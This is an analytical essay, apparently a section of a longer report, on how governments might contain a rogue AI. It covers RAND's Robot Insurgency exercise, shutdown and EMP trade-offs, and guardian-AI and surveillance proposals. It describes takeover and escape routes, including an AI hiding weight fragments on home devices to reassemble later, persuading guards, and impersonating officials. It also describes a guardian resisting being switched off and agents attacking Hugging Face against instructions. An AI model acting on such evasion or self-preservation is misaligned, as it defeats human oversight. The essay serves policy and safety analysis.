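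Vermeer suggests combining the options, for example by using AI tools first, an internet shutdown next and the pulse only as a last resort. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) would first contain the AI by cutting off the networks, chips and power it needs, because a hunter can't do this quickly. He would mainly use the hunter later. Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, so his broad agreement with it isn't independent confirmation.

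If the internet stays open during the hunt, the rogue AI can keep spreading. If governments shut the internet down first, the hunter can't reach infected machines unless technicians install it by hand. One compromise would be to cut the connections between regions and run a separate hunt inside each.

Gruetzemacher also warns that an AI could hide pieces of its weights on many home devices, along with a small program that would monitor the news and reassemble the AI once governments were restoring services. Replacing the network and computing equipment before reconnecting would be the surest protection, but it would be so expensive that he doubts anyone would do it unless the disaster had been near-existential.

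### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND ran a tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency to see how American officials might handle such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs with different players, beginning in spring 2025. The 50 players were seven current or former senior officials, ten other current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In two-hour sessions, they played the senior officials who advise the president on national security.

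In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have established that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their goals are unknown.

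The players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the US would have to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The US could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help, so wrongly identifying the attacker could ruin the response.

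Once the players knew that AI agents were responsible, all four groups considered it vital to cooperate with other countries, including China. They also wanted a private channel to Beijing set up in advance. The incident channel that the US and China agreed on in September 2026 might serve this purpose. All four groups wanted to attack the AI but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many players thought the agents had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

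Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Players disagreed about asking the public to help. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

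The exercise is good evidence about what experienced officials would want to know and which tools they would look for and not find. It provides little evidence about whether those tools would work, because RAND wrote the scenario and everyone played an American official, with nobody acting as the AI or the Chinese government. RAND also gave the players a definite culprit after a week. In a real crisis, officials might take longer to identify the culprit or get it wrong, and a capable AI might plant evidence against China to delay a joint response.

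### Defences built before the crisis

Many players concluded that the US would have to build its defences before such an attack. According to Gruetzemacher, these preparations are meant to help people survive a shutdown and to keep an AI from gaining a position that nobody could reverse.

For the first, he prioritizes supplies of food, medicine and electricity. The players in RAND's exercise also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. A hospital, for instance, could keep clean copies of its software and patient records on equipment with no network connection, then wipe its infected machines and reinstall everything. This works only if the copies are older than the intrusion. If the AI got in three months ago and the hospital keeps backups for 30 days, every copy may be infected.

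Players in one run pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so officials would need another trusted way to communicate. Dedicated radio links could work if the people at each end had practised using them and could confirm each other's identity. Otherwise, an AI imitating a minister's voice might call off the response.

For the second purpose, Gruetzemacher suggests designing robots with a hardware check that stops them unless people regularly reauthorise them. Power stations would keep physical shutdown controls that no cyberattack could bypass, and restarting a station would require more than one authorised person. As with renewable chip licences, anyone who gained control of the authorisation system could use it for sabotage.

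Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* that such defences could work even against a superintelligence if they rely on limits in physics and mathematics. Their strongest example is the one-time pad, which encrypts a message with a random key as long as the message and never used again. An interceptor can't work out the message, however intelligent they are, because the encrypted text is equally consistent with every possible message of that length.

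The AI could still steal the key or persuade someone to hand it over. Vermeer and Heitzenrater would therefore require several people to approve sensitive actions. If an AI had a 20% chance of persuading any one guard, it would have a 0.8% chance of persuading all three, provided their decisions were independent. The protection would be much weaker if the same argument or threat worked on all of them.

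*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum essay, objects that people have already defeated many of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm got into Iranian equipment that had no internet connection, and a superintelligence would probably be better at this. It might also invent weapons that nobody had prepared for. Governments would have to protect nuclear weapons, food, water and vehicles worldwide, which could take years, while an intelligence explosion might leave them months. The essay overstates RAND's confidence, since Vermeer and Heitzenrater offer only a hypothesis and accept that perfect containment may be impossible. But the essay is probably right that these defences wouldn't hold for long against a superintelligence with plenty of resources.

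The first AI to escape may be much weaker than that. Gruetzemacher describes an early period when a system is independent but hasn't spread to enough machines to stop relying on chips and networks that people can identify. A system that expected its developer to replace it might also take a big risk before it was ready. Defences that stop only these weaker systems could still prevent a catastrophe, and after a failed attempt, governments would know to improve them. The defences would help much less if an AI stayed hidden inside a company and escaped only after it had improved enormously.

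Preparation is still easier to justify than any of Vermeer's three options. The forum essay points out that preparation would help against any dangerous AI, including an open model. Even if no AI ever went rogue, working backups and emergency supplies would be useful in a cyberattack or a long power cut.

### How sure a government would need to be

The options differ greatly in how quickly they could work and whether people could undo them. For comparison, the table also includes isolating known machines.

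| Measure | Speed | Reversibility | Coverage | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating known machines | Minutes to days, with preparation | Easy to reverse | Only machines that people have found | Usually small |
| Hunter AI | Unknown | Depends on keeping control of it | Any machine it can reach and break into | Moderate, but disastrous if it goes rogue |
| Internet shutdown | About a day or more | Mostly reversible, but the AI may return | Most traffic, but not the copies themselves | Severe if it lasts |
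| Electromagnetic pulse | Probably hours for the first explosions | Some damage is permanent | Strong only in the areas below the explosions | Catastrophic, with a risk of nuclear war |

A simple calculation shows how these differences affect the evidence a government needs. Let p be the probability that an AI is rogue and will cause a catastrophe, L the harm it would do, s the chance that a measure prevents that harm, and C the harm the measure does itself. The measure is worth taking if p × s × L is greater than C, which means that p must be greater than

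C ÷ (s × L)

All the numbers below are invented. The catastrophe would cause 1,000 units of harm.

| Measure | Harm it does (C) | Chance it works (s) | Confidence needed (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating known machines | 1 | 5% | 2% |
| Hunter AI | 20 | 20% | 10% |
| Internet shutdown, with backups ready | 40 | 25% | 16% |
| Internet shutdown, without preparation | 100 | 25% | 40% |
| Electromagnetic pulse | 500 | 30% | 167%, so never |

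With these numbers, a government could isolate suspicious machines on slight evidence, but even certainty wouldn't justify the pulse. If the pulse had a 60% chance of working, the government would need 83% confidence to use it. If the pulse weakened people more than the AI, s would be negative and no level of confidence would justify using it.

Preparation lowers the confidence needed to justify an internet shutdown from 40% to 16%, because the shutdown would hurt fewer people. It can also change which measure is best. At 50% confidence, an unprepared shutdown would prevent 25 more units of harm than it caused, compared with 80 for the hunter. With backups ready, the shutdown's net benefit would rise to 85.

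Gruetzemacher proposes a simpler rule, that governments should consider a measure once the AI's damage roughly equals the damage the measure would do. That seems too permissive when officials are unsure whether the AI is rogue or whether the measure would work. If there is a 50% chance that the AI is rogue and a 25% chance that a shutdown would stop it, the harm at stake has to be at least eight times the harm from the shutdown to justify it.

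Governments might also do better to wait for more evidence. Suppose one more day of investigation would settle whether the AI was rogue, but the delay would cut an unprepared shutdown's chance of success from 25% to 15%. Shutting down the internet now has an expected benefit of 250p − 100. Waiting, and shutting it down only if the AI proves to be rogue, has an expected benefit of 50p. Waiting is better unless p is above 50%. If the AI were spreading so fast that a day's delay would make the shutdown useless, the threshold would return to 40%.

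The calculation becomes dangerous when the possible loss is enormous. If officials counted human extinction as 100,000 units because it would also prevent future generations, they would need less than 2% confidence to justify the pulse. A frightened leader could then defend dozens of nuclear explosions with very weak evidence. Officials also can't measure such a small probability reliably.

Gruetzemacher would therefore require extremely high confidence and approval at the highest political level before governments shut down power or other critical infrastructure on a large scale. He acknowledges that such confidence may not come quickly. A government that waited for it could miss the early period when isolating a few machines might have been enough.

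## Permanent worldwide surveillance and guardian AI

A permanent system that watched the whole world and could intervene by itself would save governments from gathering evidence and agreeing on a response during a crisis. Some writers would give this job to an AI, while others have considered giving it to police forces with far greater surveillance powers than any have today.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

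In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested building a guardian AI to delay the Singularity, meaning runaway technological growth with unpredictable results, until people had worked out how to make it go well. A journal version followed in 2012.

Goertzel calls the Nanny "mildly superhuman", though he also suggests it might be as far above people as people are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world, and it would control a huge number of robots along with robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems in people's homes. Its goals would include ending disease and scarcity, and preventing any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals. Several built-in limits are supposed to keep it safe:

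- It would strongly resist changing its own goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence.
- It would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
- It would listen to thoughtful people who suggested that it had misunderstood its goals.
- It would hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel's argument for building an AI Nanny has five premises: (1) nobody can halt technological progress; (2) progress lets small groups do more damage with less skill and money; (3) people will become less and less able to monitor dangerous technology themselves; (4) a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably bring about a good Singularity; and (5) restricting new technology permanently or for a very long time would be undesirable. Goertzel considers the first four likely but not certain, and the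 fifth is a value judgement. He doesn't like his own conclusion, and compares the Nanny to government, which he also finds odious but necessary.

The first premise conflicts with what the plan requires. Goertzel accepts that the plan needs either one party to impose the Nanny on everyone else or the most powerful governments to cooperate far more than they do now. But governments that could agree to put an AI in charge of the world could probably also agree to stop building dangerous AI, which would be a much smaller sacrifice. The Nanny therefore makes most sense if a treaty is possible but governments can't monitor compliance without superhuman help.

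### AI police and other global solutions

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, distinguish local solutions, which make one AI safe, from global solutions, which ensure that no AI anywhere is dangerous. A company that perfectly aligned its own model would have solved only the local problem, because a competitor could still build a dangerous one. The paper divides global solutions into four groups.

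| Group | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Governments ban advanced AI or destroy the means of making it | Needs a powerful world authority and gives up AI's benefits |
| One AI | The first very powerful AI prevents others | Other countries may treat this as an act of war |
| Many AIs | AI systems watch and restrain one another | They might fight, or one might take over |
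| Humans inside AI | People merge with AI or become part of it | The technology may be far off, and a later AI might not need the people |

Goertzel's Nanny belongs to the second group, but Turchin and colleagues also describe three weaker versions. The simplest is a surveillance network with little intelligence of its own that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. The second, built by a large international project, is an AI that relies more on vast amounts of stored knowledge than on original thought. The third is "AI police", a network of narrow AI systems, which do particular tasks well, such as finding patterns in data, but lack general intelligence.

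Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, explains how AI police might work. Governments would identify every laboratory and researcher capable of dangerous AI work and install monitoring tools in the laboratories. The system would also try to predict who was about to start a forbidden project. As a precedent, Turchin cites New Orleans, where Palantir's software analysed social network activity to identify potential criminals, whom the police then monitored more closely.

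The police would need worldwide authority, which Turchin's plan would secure by having the intelligence agency of a nuclear power, most likely the US or China, take over the world. The agency would first use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage, for example by finding a rival's nuclear weapons and learning the codes to disable them. After the takeover, it would set up the AI police and either ban advanced AI research or let it proceed slowly. Turchin says he isn't recommending this plan, which he considers dangerous and possibly immoral, and he would much prefer countries to form a UN committee on global risks. Yet he concludes that the approach might be "our only chance" of preventing a hostile superintelligence.

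Turchin's own account contains good reasons to reject the plan. He expects such an advantage to last no more than a year, so the agency would have to conquer the world and begin policing it within months. If it overestimated its lead, it could start a world war. Turchin also thinks anyone attempting this would more likely have nationalist or sectarian aims than a desire to prevent superintelligence, so they might conquer the world without making it safer.

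### Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more general reason for watching everyone. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that, always or by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back after drawing it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one so far through luck.

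His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but physicists didn't know this when Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If bombs had been easy to make, secrecy would eventually have failed because other scientists would have rediscovered the method. Governments also couldn't have removed all the glass and metal.

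Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the most widely condemned acts. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake. People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

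Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The forum essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* questions some of the hypothesis's assumptions, pointing out that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development might not continue.

The first doubt is weaker than it looks, because a few people could be enough to devastate civilisation. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, which today means over 8,000 people. We can assume for illustration that devastating civilisation would take between one and 10,000 attackers, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 would then help only if the number needed fell between those two figures, and the probability of that is about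 7.5%. Bostrom makes the same argument without this calculation and puts the reduction in risk at 5% or 10%.

He therefore considers two larger changes. States could develop "preventive policing" good enough to stop almost any individual or small group before they act, and the world could build institutions strong enough to make states cooperate. The policing would have to be extremely reliable. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99.9% of them, eight cities would still be lost. If one success could destroy the world, the chance of stopping all 8,000 would be only about 0.03%. Raising that chance to 99% would require the police to miss no more than about one attempt in a million.

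### What it would take to watch everyone

Bostrom illustrates such policing with a thought experiment, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, an official reviews the recording and can speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. The system blurs intimate parts of the body, and both AI and human supervisors monitor the officials.

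Bostrom says governments could watch the whole world for less than 1% of global economic output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. For today's population, that would be over $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 figure is an illustration of what falling prices might make possible. Nobody has tested whether AI could recognise preparations for a new kind of attack.

False alarms could harm many people even if the technology worked. Bostrom imagines governments imprisoning anyone who seems to have more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. He thinks the public would probably accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter if bombs were easy to make and had already destroyed a few cities. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

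Bostrom says his argument provides a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He deliberately says little about the disadvantages and gives no overall verdict. He doesn't say governments should build the Panopticon, though readers often take it for a recommendation. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of his argument, at first portrayed the proposal as a one-size-fits-all antidote, but its author later accepted that some of this language was sloppy. Bostrom suggests that anyone who wanted to act on the argument might begin with narrower measures, such as tracking biotechnology equipment and checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories.

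Bostrom's case for universal monitoring is much weaker for an intelligence explosion than for bombs that are easy to make. It concerns acts that more than 99% of people strongly condemn, whereas frontier AI research is a legal business with millions of customers. In an endnote, he treats a race to superintelligence as a different kind of vulnerability, because competition may force a leading developer to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing its lead to someone more reckless. He says it is less clear how domestic surveillance would help when the dangerous incentives affect states, and that it might even worsen conflict between them. A government running the dangerous project itself would have little reason to use surveillance to stop its own engineers. Global governance is therefore the part of his proposal that best fits AI.

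### Whether anyone could build a safe guardian

Making a Nanny safe may require solving most of the problem it is supposed to give people time to solve. Turchin and colleagues attribute this objection to Muehlhauser and Salamon, who argued in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) that making a Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI.

Goertzel finds it wholly implausible that a Nanny would be harder to build than an AI that repeatedly rewrites itself. Such an AI has to keep its goals intact while becoming massively more intelligent than its designers, a problem the Nanny would avoid by staying roughly as it was. He's right that this removes one serious difficulty. But the designers would still have to specify the Nanny's goals, get it to adopt them, and confirm that it had done so before giving it control of the world's robots.

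Goertzel expected advanced AI to have an explicit list of goals that its programmers could write. He conceded that turning an AI into a Nanny might be harder if its designers understood it only weakly, as with one that closely copied the human brain. Today's leading models are much closer to that case, because developers train them instead of writing out their goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so against OpenAI's instructions, and a developer that can't get an agent to follow the rules of a test isn't ready to give one authority over everybody.

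The built-in limits also depend on the Nanny's judgement. To avoid actions that most people would oppose, it would have to predict what billions of people would think of plans they had never heard of. Goertzel admits that it might misunderstand its instructions, even the one telling it to check for misunderstandings. He replies that the Nanny only has to be better than the alternatives, and that people should learn how it behaves before giving it much power. This is sensible, but a Nanny that behaved well in a trial might not continue to do so once nobody could switch it off.

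AI police would be easier to trust because they would be less intelligent, but this could also make them easier to fool. Goertzel expects the Nanny to notice forbidden research because it would be like a clever person supervising a roomful of chimpanzees. Narrow AI wouldn't have that advantage over human researchers, and it might be less capable than frontier AI systems that were doing research and trying to hide it. Turchin and colleagues suggest there may be a middle level at which the guardian is strong enough to control research but weak enough for people to control. Nobody has shown that this level exists. If it does, AI police would have to start work before any hidden project became much more capable than they were.

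### The guardian as the first runaway system

A guardian that failed could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. The Nanny would begin with powers that an escaped AI would have to steal, including control of factories and access to worldwide surveillance. It would also have orders to block any technology that threatened its goals, which could include an off switch or an AI built to replace it.

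Goertzel sees no reason for the Nanny to become greedy, since the idea that power corrupts comes from human psychology. The researcher Steve Omohundro argues that AI systems will tend to seek resources and power, but Goertzel thinks this applies mainly to systems competing with others of similar strength, and the Nanny would have no such rivals. But even a Nanny without greed could have a reason to resist being switched off. If its goal was to protect the world for 200 years, it couldn't do so once it was off. Turchin and colleagues similarly expect that building military infrastructure would be useful to almost any first powerful AI, partly because it would stop people from shutting the AI down.

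The limit on self-improvement also has a gap, because it forbids only rapid changes in intelligence. Intelligence has no agreed unit, but any quantity that grows by 1% a year becomes more than seven times as large in 200 years. By the end of its term, the Nanny could be a very different system from the one people approved.

The project might be dangerous even before the guardian was switched on. Turchin and colleagues warn that if the US built an AI to prevent China from building one, its actions could count as acts of war under international law, and China might launch a nuclear strike to stop it. MAIM is risky because it creates the same incentive to attack early, but here one side would have announced its intention to control the other. An international project would reduce the danger, but the US currently opposes even international regulation of superintelligence.

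### Tyranny and permanent mistakes

Bostrom acknowledges that universal surveillance could also protect despotic governments from rebellion and let an intolerant majority control every part of life. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if a bad ideology captured it, people might never be able to try an alternative. If AI watched the recordings and controlled the drones, there would be fewer officials who could refuse a ruler's orders.

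As protections, Bostrom suggests building the surveillance system in advance but keeping most of it on standby. It could also require several independent parties to approve any use, and could show officials only the information they legitimately need. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a hastier and more oppressive one during a crisis.

Shared control is the best of these ideas, but it works only while the parties are independent. If one country had conquered the world, as in Turchin's scenario, no outside party could refuse permission. Standby mode would spare people constant monitoring, but the next government would inherit the cameras. Bostrom quotes Julian Sanchez's warning that such a system, "once established, would be difficult to dismantle", and calls the danger "turnkey totalitarianism".

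Goertzel is less reassuring about the risk that developers might secretly program the Nanny to obey them. He says they would have reason not to, since anyone who suspected them might capture and torture them to get the password. He also suggests an open, international and democratic development process, which would protect against this much better if anyone could organise it.

An expiry date would limit the time available for things to go wrong. Suppose a guardian had a 0.5% chance each year of failing disastrously or falling under a tyrant's control. The chance of this happening at least once would be about 63% over 200 years and under 10% over 20 years. The 0.5% is invented, but the example shows that 200 years is a long time to rely on any institution. Goertzel calls the 200-year figure somewhat arbitrary.

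His expiry date also has a serious flaw, because the Nanny must hand control to a more intelligent AI instead of returning it to people. If nobody had learned to build a safe one by then, the Nanny would have to break its instructions or put an unsafe AI in charge. Goertzel suggests relaunching the Nanny for another couple of centuries, but that could make the guardian permanent, which his fifth premise was supposed to rule out. A safer design would switch the guardian off automatically unless a large majority of governments voted to renew it every few years, though this would work only if the guardian did not resist being switched off.

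Limiting a guardian's scope is more promising than setting a distant expiry date. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to stop acts that almost everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation. A guardian that only prevented unauthorised AI training would need much less power than one that also had to abolish disease. But governments often find new uses for a surveillance system, and Bostrom himself counts its usefulness against ordinary crime as a benefit.

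Goertzel considers what would happen if people discovered a fatal flaw after starting the Nanny, and his whole answer is "Oops". People can vote to reverse most policies that turn out to be mistakes, but a guardian that prevents interference with its goals would remove that option. Its designers would therefore need to get far more right on the first attempt than legislators usually do.

### Watching people or watching chips

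Chip monitoring is much less intrusive because it covers far fewer targets. Turchin and colleagues counted about 200 chip factories worldwide and estimated that there are thousands of large data centres, supercomputers and similar sites. An intermediate option would be to monitor both chips and the people with the skills for frontier AI research, who number in the tens of thousands by Scher's estimate.

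| What governments watch | Approximate number | What this could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and large data centres | Thousands | Large training runs and large groups of AI researchers | Small projects on ordinary hardware |
| AI researchers | Tens of thousands | Secret work by known experts | People who learned the skills unnoticed, and research by AI |
| Everyone | Over 8 billion | Small projects that people run | Research by AI with little human involvement, and projects that governments protect |

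Watching people would help most if better algorithms let someone train a dangerous AI on a home computer. A chip register would then be almost useless, but a freedom tag might still show its wearer setting up the project. Bostrom points out that the authorities wouldn't need to break encryption, because the cameras would record what people typed and what appeared on their screens. Universal monitoring could also stop an attack with a home-made virus, which chip monitoring can't.

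Surveillance tags would be much less useful once AI did the research, because most of what research agents do never appears on a screen in front of a person. A tag might record an engineer starting the agents in the morning, then nothing unusual for weeks while the agents designed a successor. To follow the research, governments would have to monitor the computers the agents run on, which is easier while most of the useful ones are in large data centres.

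The wider system would also take longer to build. Bostrom expects something like the Panopticon to need many years, plus the time to win political support, while an intelligence explosion might take one or two years. Governments would have to start before they knew whether small projects would become dangerous, and everyone would lose privacy in the meantime. Tags for 50,000 AI researchers would cost only $7 million a year at Bostrom's illustrative price, and governments could remove them if the danger passed. Researchers would have good reason to object, but an abusive government would gain far less power from watching 50,000 specialists than from watching everyone.
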